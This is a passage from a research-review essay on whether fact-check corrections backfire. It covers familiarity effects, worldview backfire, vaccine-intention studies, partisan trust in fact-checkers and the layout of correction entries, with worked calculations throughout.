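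The figures for particular methods are rough because they come from few results, and Ye and colleagues did not adjust them for other differences between the experiments. About three quarters of the results in the meta-analysis come from tests within a day of the first exposure, when people still remember much of what they learned.

### Familiarity and recollection

The delay matters because remembering a claim can involve two separate processes. Familiarity is the feeling of having met something before, without any details. Recollection brings back the occasion, including where the claim appeared and how somebody judged it. A person who hears the margarine claim again may recollect that a fact-checker rejected it because plastics are polymers, or may feel only that it sounds familiar, which makes it seem truer.

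Ye and colleagues note that warning people that a source is unreliable may help only if they remember the warning when they judge the statement. Recollection weakens more with age than familiarity does, which may be why belief in corrected myths returned faster among people over 65 in the experiments by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky.

A simple calculation shows how much forgetting it would take for an entry to do harm. Let R be the share of readers who recollect the verdict and accept it. Let a be the share of the other readers who believe the claim when they meet it again, and b the share of people who would believe it on meeting it for the first time. Belief among readers of the entry is (1 − R) × a, which is higher than b only if:

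R < 1 − b / a

Suppose 30% of people would believe the margarine claim on first hearing it, and familiarity raises this to 40% among readers who have forgotten the verdict. If nobody who remembers the verdict believes the claim, the entry does harm only when fewer than 25% of its readers remember the verdict. When half of them remember it, only 20% believe the claim, fewer than if nobody had read the entry. If familiarity raised belief to 60% instead, the entry would do harm once fewer than half remembered the verdict. A well-known experiment with a myth-and-fact flyer seemed to show that readers could forget enough for harm to begin.

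## Whether repeating a myth in order to correct it strengthens it

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offered doctors a flyer for educating patients about flu vaccination. It listed myths, such as that the side effects are worse than the flu, and answered them with facts. Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz gave some people this flyer and others a version with only the facts. Right after reading the full flyer, people called 4% of the myths true and 3% of the facts false. Half an hour later, they called 15% of the myths true and 2% of the facts false. By then they were also less favourable to vaccination, and less inclined to get vaccinated, than people who had read no flyer. The facts-only flyer improved attitudes and intentions at both times.

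The three researchers never published the experiment. Other psychologists know it mostly from Schwarz et al. (2007), a book chapter that describes it in about two pages and doesn't give the number of participants. The rise from 4% to 15% shows that people forgot verdicts, but it doesn't show a backfire, because the chapter doesn't report what share of the myths people believed without reading a flyer. That share could have been far more than 15%. The evidence for a backfire is the drop in attitudes and intentions. This drop fits the familiarity explanation, because the same flyer had improved both at first.

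### Warnings that older people misremembered

In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues showed health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel" to 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. After each claim, the word "true" or "false" appeared for a second and a half. Some claims appeared once and others three times, always with the label. Half an hour or three days later, participants marked each claim as true, false or new.

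After half an hour, repeated warnings helped the older participants. They judged 28% of the claims labelled false to be true if they had seen one warning, and 17% if they had seen three. After three days, the figures were 28% and 40%, so the extra warnings had made them more likely to call the claims true. Younger participants still benefited from the extra warnings after three days, judging 24% of the claims to be true with one warning and 14% with three. Skurnik and colleagues concluded that the older participants had learned the labels but forgotten them within three days, while the claims still felt familiar.

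In a second experiment, some participants saw claims twice with question marks and learned only on the third showing whether they were true. Their situation resembled that of someone who consults a register after hearing a claim several times. Twenty minutes later, of the claims labeled false, the older participants called 35% of those they had seen three times true, compared with 24% of those they had seen only once.

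Neither experiment included people who had never seen the claims, so the results show that three warnings can be worse than one for older people, but not that a warning is worse than none. The three-day result rests on only about 16 older people, because the researchers split the 32 between the two delays. For ethical reasons, they used only true claims and labelled some of them false. Someone who forgot a label but half knew the fact would have answered "true". This could have inflated the errors somewhat, but it doesn't explain why three warnings did more harm than one.

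Schwarz also worried that people might remember where they read a claim but not what the source concluded. In 2000, people credited an internet rumor about flesh-eating bananas to the CDC and the *Los Angeles Times*, both of which had tried to debunk it. Similarly, someone might remember reading the margarine claim on a fact-checking site and repeat it more confidently because of where they read it. The banana rumor is only one anecdote, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

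### How the advice changed

These two experiments had a large influence on advice to communicators. In 2011, Cook and Lewandowsky described the flyer experiment in *The Debunking Handbook Part 2*, a free guide for anyone who had to deal with misinformation. They declared that "the backfire effect is real" and recommended that communicators ideally "avoid mentioning the myth altogether". They cited the 2005 paper on older adults as the source for the flyer experiment, but that paper doesn't contain a flyer. A reader who saw the reference would have assumed that the experiment was published.

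In a review, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012) repeated the advice to avoid restating a myth when correcting it, and Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) still warned that many corrections make false information easier to accept by repeating it. A register can't follow this advice, because people search for entries by the claim, and a verdict makes no sense without the claim it judges.

By 2017, Lewandowsky had helped run the experiments in which belief in corrected myths gradually rose again over three weeks but never exceeded its starting level. In a post for Skeptical Science (2017), he still kept the recommendation "as a precaution". He expected corrections to backfire with distracted people, such as drivers who hear a correction on the radio.

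Three years later, Lewandowsky, Cook and 20 co-authors (2020) withdrew the general advice in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*. They wrote that exhaustive attempts to produce a backfire through familiarity alone "have come up empty", and that nobody should avoid debunking for fear of one. They still saw little point in publicly correcting a myth that hardly anyone has heard, such as that earwax can dissolve concrete, because time is limited and a correction could draw attention to fringe ideas. However, they thought that first hearing a myth in a correction does little to make people believe it.

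### Where a backfire should be easiest to find

The calculation at the end of the previous section implies that an entry does harm only when R, the share of readers who recollect the verdict, is low. Researchers looking for a backfire effect should therefore make R small, for instance by using a long delay, distracted readers or a verdict without an explanation. They should also use claims that are new to the participants, because the first encounter adds the most familiarity.

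Most early tests used myths that people already knew. Cameron and colleagues (2013) tested several flu vaccine messages, including the CDC flyer, and measured people's knowledge beforehand and a week later. All the messages reduced misconceptions. The myth-and-fact format did best and the facts-only format did worst, the opposite of what the unpublished experiment found. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) also found that corrections that repeated the false information worked better than corrections that avoided it. They suggested that thinking of the claim and the correction together helps people notice the conflict and update their beliefs.

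### Claims that nobody had heard

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments with a total of 1,718 participants in the United States. From 48 candidates, the researchers chose six true and six false claims that were unfamiliar to people in a separate survey. One true claim was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Each fact-check consisted of the claim, the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a tick or a cross. The researchers left out explanations because these would have made the verdicts easier to remember.

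A week after reading the fact-checks, participants rated their agreement with 24 statements that would follow from the claims or conflict with them, and then rated the claims themselves. A comparison group took only the final questionnaire. In the third experiment, participants also had to memorise a pattern of dots while reading each fact-check. The pattern was either trivial or hard enough to distract them.

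| Average score for false claims, from 0 to 10 | Never saw the claims | Read only the fact-checks, a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, inferences | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Experiment 1, direct belief | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Experiment 2, inferences | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Experiment 2, direct belief | 4.29 | 3.99 |
| Experiment 3, easy pattern, inferences | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| Experiment 3, easy pattern, direct belief | 4.52 | 4.02 |
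| Experiment 3, hard pattern, inferences | 5.11 | 5.08 |
| Experiment 3, hard pattern, direct belief | 4.52 | 4.16 |

The top row shows a small backfire effect. If the fact-checks had no effect, a difference that large would arise only about 2% of the time. On its own, this result could have been published as a demonstration that fact-checks spread misinformation. But the second experiment repeated the procedure with more people in each group and showed no effect, and in the third, the fact-checks reduced belief among readers who weren't distracted. Across the three experiments, the inference scores were about nine times more likely if fact-checks had no effect than if they had one.

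Dropout may have skewed the comparison. People in the comparison group had to attend only one session, but the others had to return after a week, and between 16% and 32% of them didn't. Those who returned may have been more conscientious than the comparison group and better at remembering verdicts.

The second experiment also allows a rough estimate of how close these readers came to a backfire. One group had seen only the claims, without any verdict, and had an average inference score of 5.51 a week later. Another group had read the fact-checks and answered almost immediately, with an average of 3.65. Suppose that people who forget a verdict answer like the claim-only group and people who remember it answer like the group tested immediately. The average after a week is then:

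(1 − R) × 5.51 + R × 3.65

This equals 5.01, the score of people who never saw the claims, when R is 0.27. The measured average of 4.99 corresponds to an R of 0.28, so by this estimate familiarity and remembered verdicts almost cancelled out. For direct belief, the same calculation gives a break-even R of 0.29 and an estimated R of 0.40. This margin is wider, perhaps because seeing the claim again reminded people of its verdict. Familiarity therefore weakened the corrections but didn't outweigh them.

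None of the three experiments had a delay longer than a week, and more forgetting could have caused a backfire. But a longer delay would also weaken familiarity, as it did in the month-long experiment by Henderson, Simons and Barr, so it wouldn't necessarily cause one.

The fact-checks helped participants more if they had already seen the claims. A week later, these participants' average belief was 3.82, compared with 5.06 in the group that saw only the claims. So a verdict alone still helped people who had seen the claim elsewhere, though by then it no longer reliably helped people who were new to it.

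### Denials that come out of nowhere

In one of two experiments, Autry and Duarte (2021) found that denying something nobody had suggested made people rely on it more. They argued that such a denial takes more thought than a claim followed by the word "FALSE", where readers can see what the verdict refers to, and that the extra thought might make the denied idea more familiar. Their participants read stories of several paragraphs, in which a sentence such as "the car was not blue" might appear although nobody had mentioned a blue car. In the first experiment, which used one story, people who read only the denial relied on the denied detail more than people who read neither the detail nor the denial. In the second, which used a wider range of stories, the difference was not statistically significant.

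Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, suspected that the oddness of the denials was to blame. Another of the stories denied that a table was square without having mentioned a table before, and a reader might reasonably assume that the writer had a reason for mentioning it. The researchers therefore wrote news reports in which the denial concerned the cause of an event and sounded natural. In one, a football club has dropped its star player from an important match, and the chairman says this isn't because of a failed drug test.

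The gap explanation of continued influence also predicts a backfire here, because the only cause anyone mentions is the one the chairman denies.

The first experiment, in which 276 participants answered open questions such as what should happen next, showed no backfire. In the second, 604 participants answered mostly on rating scales. Right after reading, those who had seen only the denial were less inclined to accept the denied cause than those who had seen neither the cause nor the denial (d = 0.48). After a week, the difference had vanished (d = 0.04), and the results were about 12 times more likely if the denial had no effect than if it had one. The denials did not harm people new to the claim but protected them only briefly, as the fact-checks of new claims had.

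The third experiment did produce a kind of backfire. Prike and colleagues compared two stories in which readers tended to trust the denial with two in which they tended not to. In one of the distrusted denials, a city spokesperson says that a budget deficit isn't due to the cost of a sports arena. The distrusted denials made participants mention the denied cause more often when they wrote their own answers, but had no effect on the same participants' ratings. One participant wrote that the arena was probably responsible because officials said it wasn't. This person had thought about the source and rejected the denial, which has little to do with familiarity. If the source is unreliable, that conclusion may be sensible.

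Unlike these denials, register entries normally quote a claim and name someone who has made it, so readers know why the entry exists. Autry and Duarte's result therefore applies more to a politician who volunteers a denial than to an entry in Full Fact's archive.

### Vaccine myths, tested twice

Until recently, some of the best published evidence for familiarity backfire came from Pluviano and colleagues (2017). They divided 120 people in Italy and the UK among four groups, one of which read ten vaccine myths, each next to a fact. A week later, this group believed more strongly in vaccine side effects and in a link between vaccines and autism, and was less inclined to vaccinate, than a control group that had read unrelated health advice. Photographs of children with measles, mumps and rubella also backfired, which familiarity can't explain, since they didn't repeat any myths. In 2019, the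 same team reported a similar result for pairing myths with facts in a study of 60 parents.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the 2017 experiment with the original materials and 380 people in the UK. They added a group that read the ten myths with only the label "myth", the format that should be most likely to cause a familiarity backfire. They also asked seven questions each about side effects, autism and vaccination intentions, whereas Pluviano and colleagues had asked one about each.

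No group believed the myths significantly more than the control group, either immediately or after a week. Right after reading myths and facts together, participants were less worried about side effects and believed less in a link between vaccines and autism. After a week, both differences were smaller and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the corrections changed participants' intentions to vaccinate, and none backfired among parents or among the third of participants with the strongest doubts about vaccines.

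The different questions don't fully explain the failure to replicate, because there was no backfire on the three original questions either. The 2017 experiment had only about 30 people per group, so chance is a likely explanation. Vaccine hesitancy in Italy and the UK at that time may also have contributed. The replication was too small to rule out a slight increase, but it could have detected the fairly large effects reported in the original.

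### How noisy answers imitate a backfire

People don't answer the same question identically every time. They misread it, change their minds about what a 3 means or click in the wrong place. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If one question has reliability r, the average of k similar questions has reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

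The seven-question scales in the vaccine replication had reliabilities of at least 0.87. If a scale's reliability is 0.87, a typical single question from it has a reliability of about 0.49, so around half of the variation in answers to that question would be noise.

Random error in people's answers can make a correction seem to backfire for some individuals, though it doesn't push the group's average in any particular direction. Suppose a correction lowers everybody's belief by exactly one point, and each answer contains random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers ask one question before and after the correction, about 32% of participants will give a higher answer afterwards, even though they all believe the claim less. If the researchers average seven questions with independent errors, the share falls to about 11%.

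In the vaccine replication, for example, the control group read nothing about vaccines, yet 20% of its members scored higher for vaccine misconceptions right afterwards than at the start. In the group that read myths and facts, only 5% did. Without the control group, a researcher could have mistaken that 5% for people on whom the correction backfired.

An analysis of the participants who believed a myth least at the start could find a backfire effect that didn't happen. Many of their first answers will have been too low by accident, and those participants will tend to answer higher the next time, whatever they read in between.

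Noise can also mislead researchers who compare group averages, especially in small experiments. If answers on a scale from 0 to 5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 and each group had 30 people, differences of 0.4 points between groups would be common even if the correction did nothing. Half of those differences would look like a backfire, and a surprising backfire is easier to publish than another modest success.

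Open-ended questions have their own bias. People who have never heard of a failed drug test will almost never mention one, so their score starts close to zero. A correction that mentions drugs can raise that score but can hardly lower it. Prike and colleagues warn that this may make a correction seem to backfire when it hasn't, which is a reason for caution about the backfire they found with distrusted denials.

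### What the experiments leave open

The experiments with new claims put a rough upper limit on the average harm. People who had never seen the claims had a combined inference score of 5.06. Readers of the fact-checks scored 5.01, or 5.12 if the distracted readers from the third experiment replace the undistracted ones. Given the margins of error, a true increase of more than about 0.2 points out of ten is unlikely, even with distracted readers. The invented example at the start assumed that an entry lowered belief by 3 points in each believer and raised it by 0.2 points in each newcomer. At those rates, an entry would do more harm than good only if it reached more than 15 newcomers for every believer.

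This limit applies to readers like those in the experiments, who were about 40 on average and looked at every verdict for at least a few seconds. A person who sees only the claim in a search result is closer to the claim-only group, in which belief rose. Evidence is also lacking for older people who haven't seen a claim before. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky found no backfire in people aged up to 87, but they used common myths, and the experiments with new claims didn't analyse older participants separately.

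Distrust of the source is a more plausible cause of backfires than familiarity. Some readers may see a fact-checker as being just as self-interested as participants found the city spokesperson in the budget story, particularly when the claim is about a politician those readers support.

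## Whether people reject corrections that challenge their politics

Readers may also reject a correction because they dislike what it implies. Researchers call it "worldview backfire" when a correction makes readers believe a false claim more because the correction challenges their identity or convictions. Two small experiments with American students made the idea famous. Much larger experiments have since failed to find the effect, although people tend to give less weight to corrections they find unwelcome.

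### Iraq's missing weapons

In the first experiment in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read an invented news story in the fall of 2005. In it, President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the story added that a CIA report had found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq at the time of the invasion and no program to make them. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before US forces arrived.

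Of the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%. The conservative result would have disappeared if four or five students had answered differently. The main analysis used all 130, placed on a scale from −3 for strongly liberal to 3 for strongly conservative, and estimated the correction's effect on agreement as:

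0.240 + 0.359 × ideology

So the correction lowered agreement by about 0.8 points among the most liberal students and raised it by about 1.3 among the most conservative.

Nyhan and Reifler ran further experiments in spring 2006 with 197 students. Correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue raised agreement with it from 36% to 67% among conservatives and hardly changed it among the others. But a second Iraq experiment, with a shorter correction and a simpler question, reduced conservatives' belief in the weapons. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on centrists and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. A fifth experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, produced no notable result. The backfire appeared in two of the five experiments.

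The claims in both backfires left room for argument. A student could accept that the invaders found no weapons and still think that Saddam Hussein had hidden them. The tax correction was that revenue had fallen after the cuts, which doesn't settle whether it would have been higher without them. Most economists think it would have been, but the story didn't mention this. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the simpler question in the second Iraq experiment may have left less room for such arguments. They also note that the Bush administration had by then stopped emphasizing the weapons as a reason for the war, so conservatives had less to defend.

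### Arguing back or ignoring

Nyhan and Reifler explain that readers argue with an unwelcome correction in their heads and end up more convinced of their original belief. Suppose a supporter of the Iraq war can think of three reasons to believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and one reason to doubt it. The correction supplies a second reason for doubt. The reader then searches for objections and recalls three more reasons to believe, perhaps that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. The reader now has six reasons to believe and two to doubt, and feels surer than before.

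A reader who ignores the correction does none of this and keeps the same belief. The liberals who read about stem cells may have ignored the correction, though it could also have had an effect too small to detect. A register entry that backfires is worse than one that readers ignore, because it strengthens the false belief instead of only wasting the work of writing it.

Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the media could explain their results, because people who distrust a source should simply ignore it. That isn't always so. In the story about the sports arena, one participant blamed the arena precisely because officials had denied it. But distrust has to be extreme before it has this effect. According to Bayes' rule, a reader who sees the verdict "false" should multiply the odds that the claim is true by:

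P(verdict "false" if the claim is true) / P(verdict "false" if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim from their own party is 50% likely to be true, and believes that the fact-checker rejects 90% of false claims but also 60% of true ones from that party. Even with this low opinion of the fact-checker, the reader should lower their estimate to 40% if the fact-checker rejects the claim. The estimate should stay at 50% if the reader thinks the fact-checker rejects 90% of claims whether or not they're true. It should rise only if the reader thinks the fact-checker is more likely to reject true claims than false ones.

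### Larger tests

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for worldview backfire on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections of misleading statements by politicians of both main parties, and chose polarized issues because a backfire should be easiest to find there. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports that no correction caused one. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

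An earlier version of the research, described by Poynter (2016), covered 36 issues and found that corrections backfired on one, the Iraqi weapons. The effect disappeared when Wood and Porter phrased the correction more simply. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no backlash in three more large experiments, one with a nationally representative sample.

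Chance probably accounts for some of the early findings. Reports of worldview backfire come from subgroups, such as conservatives in one study and people worried about vaccines in another. If a correction has no effect and researchers examine ten separate subgroups, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant backfire. Unreliable survey questions also contribute. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, compared questions and found that apparent backfires were associated with inconsistent answers.

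Nyhan has since changed his assessment. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and objects to how journalists generalised from the 2010 paper. He and Reifler had also joined Wood and Porter in an experiment on a statement Donald Trump made about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs whichever candidate people supported.

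False political beliefs nevertheless last for years. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans, and 51% of Republicans, still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan attributes this partly to forgetting and partly to politicians and media repeating the claims to their own side. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans immediately accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 acceptance had fallen back to its earlier level. This reversal came after people had heard the rumor many more times, not because the certificate had backfired.

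Partisans can also accept a fact without accepting what it seems to imply. They may blame somebody else for it or say they don't trust the figures. A fact-check can therefore correct a supporter's belief about a politician's statement without changing their opinion of the politician.

### Vaccine myths and the intention to vaccinate

A correction can also lower belief in a myth but have an unwanted effect on what people plan to do. Nyhan and Reifler's *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (2015) describes a survey experiment with 1,000 American adults in 2012. One group read text from the CDC's website explaining that the flu vaccine can't give people the flu, another read about the dangers of flu, and a control group read neither. Beforehand, about a quarter of all participants said they were very or extremely concerned about serious side effects from vaccines.

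| | Less worried, control group | Less worried, after correction | Most worried, control group | Most worried, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the vaccine can cause flu | 39% | 27% | 70% | 51% |
| Said they were likely to get vaccinated | no significant change | no significant change | 46% | 27% |

The message about the dangers of flu changed neither beliefs nor intentions to get vaccinated. After reading the correction, the people most worried about side effects believed the myth less, but they also became less likely to say they would get vaccinated. Familiarity with the myth therefore can't explain the drop in intentions, and the drop isn't a worldview backfire in the sense of a rise in false belief. Nyhan and Reifler infer that these people defended their overall dislike of vaccines by thinking of other objections, but they didn't measure those thoughts or whether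 anyone got vaccinated. An earlier study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had found the same pattern among the parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines.

The drop is large, but it comes from roughly 80 worried people in each group. *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (Haglin, 2017) repeated the flu experiment and did not reproduce the backfire. The vaccine replication by Ecker and colleagues also found no drop in intentions among its most doubtful participants, but it had only about 25 of them in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate drop.

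The largest test of intentions is *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (2023), by Porter, Velez and Wood. They showed 10,600 people false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, such as that mRNA vaccines alter DNA, followed in some cases by real fact-checks. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, but had less effect on the most sceptical third. They did not detectably raise or lower intentions to get vaccinated.

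This makes it unlikely that corrections generally lower people's intention to vaccinate, but it doesn't rule out that they do so among a worried minority. The drop in the flu experiment was about half a standard deviation in a quarter of the population, which averages to about 0.13 over everyone. Porter and colleagues could reliably detect only average effects of 0.27 or more, so they could have missed a drop that small. The evidence suggests that correcting a vaccine myth usually leaves intentions unchanged, so a health agency's list of myths probably won't get more people vaccinated.

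### Who trusts fact-checkers

Americans' opinions of fact-checkers divide by party. In a 2019 Pew survey, reported in Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019), 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favor one side, compared with 29% of Democrats and 47% of independents. Park (2026) surveyed 1,580 American adults for *Comparison of Objectivity, Transparency, Contextualization, and Trust Between Fact-Checking Sites and News Organizations*. Respondents rated fact-checking sites somewhat below news organizations for objectivity and trust but above them for giving context.

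News organizations are a low standard of comparison. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) polled 1,036 American adults on what makes them likely to consider information factual, though it didn't ask about fact-checkers. In the poll, 49% said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, compared with 19% for federal agencies and 17% for the media. A register that cites scientific evidence directly may therefore persuade more people than one that relies on its own reputation.

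Trust in official sources also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in federal agencies for information about the government rose from 26% to 49%. Among Democrats, it fell from 72% to 41%. An official myth-and-fact page can therefore gain trust among one party's supporters and lose it among the other's, even if its text stays the same. Some of the distrust may be deserved, given how the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism.

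Fact-checks can still work on people who distrust fact-checkers. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts, with or without warning labels on most of the false ones. The labels reduced belief in false posts and willingness to share them, even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. The Psychologist reports two possible reasons. People may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, like the reader in the Bayesian example. They may also worry that sharing something labelled false would hurt their reputation, which would reduce sharing without changing belief.

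Who issues a fact-check still makes some difference. In September 2025, Isolde Hegemann had 1,450 Republicans use a simulated social media feed. Fact-checks led them to engage less with false political statements and more with true ones. But checks attributed to AI, or to Community Notes written by other users, reduced engagement with misleading posts more than checks by independent fact-checkers did. Explaining how a fact-check was done may also narrow the gap between the parties. In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism?*, an experiment with 526 people, it reduced partisan differences in how credible the fact-checker seemed. In the AP-NORC poll, 71% said that such an explanation was very or extremely important to them.

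### Agreement between fact-checkers and the choice of claims

Critics accuse fact-checkers of letting their politics influence their verdicts. Researchers can test part of this by finding claims that two fact-checkers both rated, matching their rating scales and counting how often they agree. In these studies, American fact-checkers mostly agree on clear falsehoods but disagree more about statements in the middle of the scale, where one may choose "half true" and another "mostly false".

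The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because registers contain mostly false claims. Suppose two fact-checkers each rate 85 of the same 100 claims false and agree on 80 of the 100. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on 74.5 on average (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

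A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so 80% agreement is unimpressive here. High agreement is good evidence that verdicts aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they're unbiased, since two fact-checkers may share the same politics or copy from each other.

It is harder to defend the choice of claims with such figures, because comparing verdicts leaves out the claims that fact-checkers decided not to check. In Fox News' *American trust in media reaches record low in new Gallup poll*, a conservative critic named Graham complains that fact-checkers "don't budge" when people compare Trump to Hitler but respond quickly when somebody calls a Democrat a socialist. Fact-checkers can reply that the comparison with Hitler is an opinion, which evidence can't settle, but calling someone a socialist is often an opinion too, so the reply works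 only if they leave opinions about both parties unchecked.

A fact-checker can select claims in a biased way and still rate each one correctly. Imagine that politicians of two parties each make 100 false statements, and a fact-checker correctly rates 60 from one party and 30 from the other. Readers who look up one of these statements will get the right answer, but those who count entries will conclude that one party makes false statements twice as often, and its supporters will have good reason to call the register unfair. Fact-checkers can answer that they choose claims that are prominent or spreading widely, which needn't be equally common in both parties. That answer would be more convincing if they published their selection rules and the claims they considered but didn't check.

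## How the layout of an entry affects readers

When psychologists compared the main layouts for fact-check entries, the order of the parts made little difference. It mattered more whether readers got both the false claim and the facts that replace it. Guides to debunking have given firm advice on layout, but much of it is based on theory alone.

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, used the claim that alcohol promotes sleep as one of their examples. An entry on it could take any of these forms:

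| Layout | Entry |
|---|---|
| Myth then fact | Alcohol promotes sleep. This is a myth. Alcohol disturbs sleep. |
| Fact then myth | Alcohol disturbs sleep. It is a myth that alcohol promotes sleep. |
| Truth sandwich | Alcohol disturbs sleep. It is a myth that alcohol promotes sleep. People who drink before bed wake more often. |
| Facts only | Alcohol disturbs sleep. |
| Bare label | Alcohol promotes sleep: false. |

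Putting the myth first reminds readers of what they believe just before the correction contradicts it, which should help them notice the conflict. People also tend to remember well what they read last, which here is the fact. Putting the fact first may help too, because people often remember the beginning of a text well, and a reader who has just learned that alcohol disturbs sleep may be more critical of the myth that follows. The truth sandwich is meant to combine these advantages by putting facts at the start and end and the myth in the middle, where it should be least memorable.

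An entry that states only facts can't make the myth more familiar. It may also keep readers from confusing the two later, since people who read a mixture of myths and facts can forget which were which. But readers may not notice that the facts contradict something they believe. An entry that only labels a claim false makes the contradiction obvious, but it doesn't explain why the claim is false or what is true instead.

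### Myth first or fact first

In the first of four experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 588 Americans read an article in which contrarian scientists disputed that humans cause global warming, followed by a correction of about 560 words. Depending on the group, the correction put the myths first, put the facts first or left the myths out. The three groups ended up with similarly accurate views of climate change overall, averaging 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50 on a five-point scale.

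The groups differed on one question, which asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction put the figure at 97%. People who read the myth first estimated 77% on average, compared with 89% for those who read the fact first and 88% for those who read only facts. A short, striking fact may work better at the top of an entry, but one question is weak evidence for this.

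In the second experiment, 1,002 people taking an online course on climate science denial watched four lectures, two with the myth first and two with the fact first. Their knowledge scores rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, and the order made no difference. The scores started so high that neither order could have raised them much.

The last two experiments used entries of about 65 words on subjects such as alcohol, hypnotism and flu, and included topics on which participants read nothing. Among 99 people tested immediately, every layout reduced belief in the myths and none clearly beat the others. Among 197 students tested one or three weeks later, myth-first entries worked better than fact-first entries and about as well as entries with only facts. The advantage over fact-first entries was about half a point out of ten, based on a rough calculation from the published statistics. Compared with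 reading nothing, reading a myth-first entry lowered belief by more than two points.

These experiments also tested pages that corrected three myths without including any true statements, as many pages in a register do. The pages reduced belief in the myths as much as the standard layout did. But one to three weeks later, people who had read only corrected myths about a topic rated true statements about it as less true than people who had read nothing did. They may have concluded that most of what they hear about the topic is false, which would make them worse at telling true claims from false ones. Swire-Thompson and colleagues caution that the test may have produced this effect, because it mixed the corrected myths with related facts that these participants hadn't seen.

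### With or without the myth

*COVID-19 myth-busting* (Challenger, Sumner and Bott, 2022) tested poster-like images with the logo of Britain's National Health Service. The myths, 11 in all, came from the World Health Organization and fact-checking websites. Some participants saw a question, such as whether COVID-19 vaccination is mandatory, followed by its answer. Others saw only the fact, or the fact followed by the myth. All the posters gave a short explanation. In the main analysis, 1,291 people in the UK rated their agreement with the myths before seeing the posters, immediately afterwards and 6 to 20 days later.

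All three layouts reduced agreement, and part of the reduction lasted until the final test. Every participant saw posters, so some of the drop could have come from rating the same myths repeatedly. On average, the layouts worked equally well. But among people who had strongly believed a myth, the fact alone reduced agreement less than the other two layouts immediately afterwards. This result also appeared in a second sample of 2,084 people. By the final test, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

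At that point, the question-and-answer posters did better than the fact-then-myth posters among the strongest believers (p = 0.031). Challenger and colleagues recommend the question-and-answer layout partly for this reason, though they call the statistical difference weak. They compared three pairs of layouts at two times, which makes six comparisons. If these were independent and the layouts equally good, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 17% of the time.

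In the facts-only entries on these posters, the fact could be a plain denial that still contained the words of the myth, such as that COVID-19 vaccination is not mandatory. The facts-only entry about alcohol avoided the myth completely. Neither kind worked better than entries that stated the myth, so a register can quote the claims it corrects without becoming less effective.

### The truth sandwich

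The truth sandwich became popular before anyone had compared it properly with simpler layouts. In *Debunking nutrition myths*, König (2023) found that it reduced agreement with myths about food, but didn't test it against another layout. In *How to debunk misinformation?*, Kotz, Giese and König (2023) made that comparison with 4,906 people in Germany, who read about 200 words on COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food. The two layouts contained the same paragraphs in a different order.

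Both layouts reduced belief in the myth they addressed. Kotz and colleagues had predicted that the truth sandwich would work better, but they found no difference between the two, even though their sample was large enough to detect a small one. The texts were less effective with people who distrusted science or already held strong opposing attitudes.

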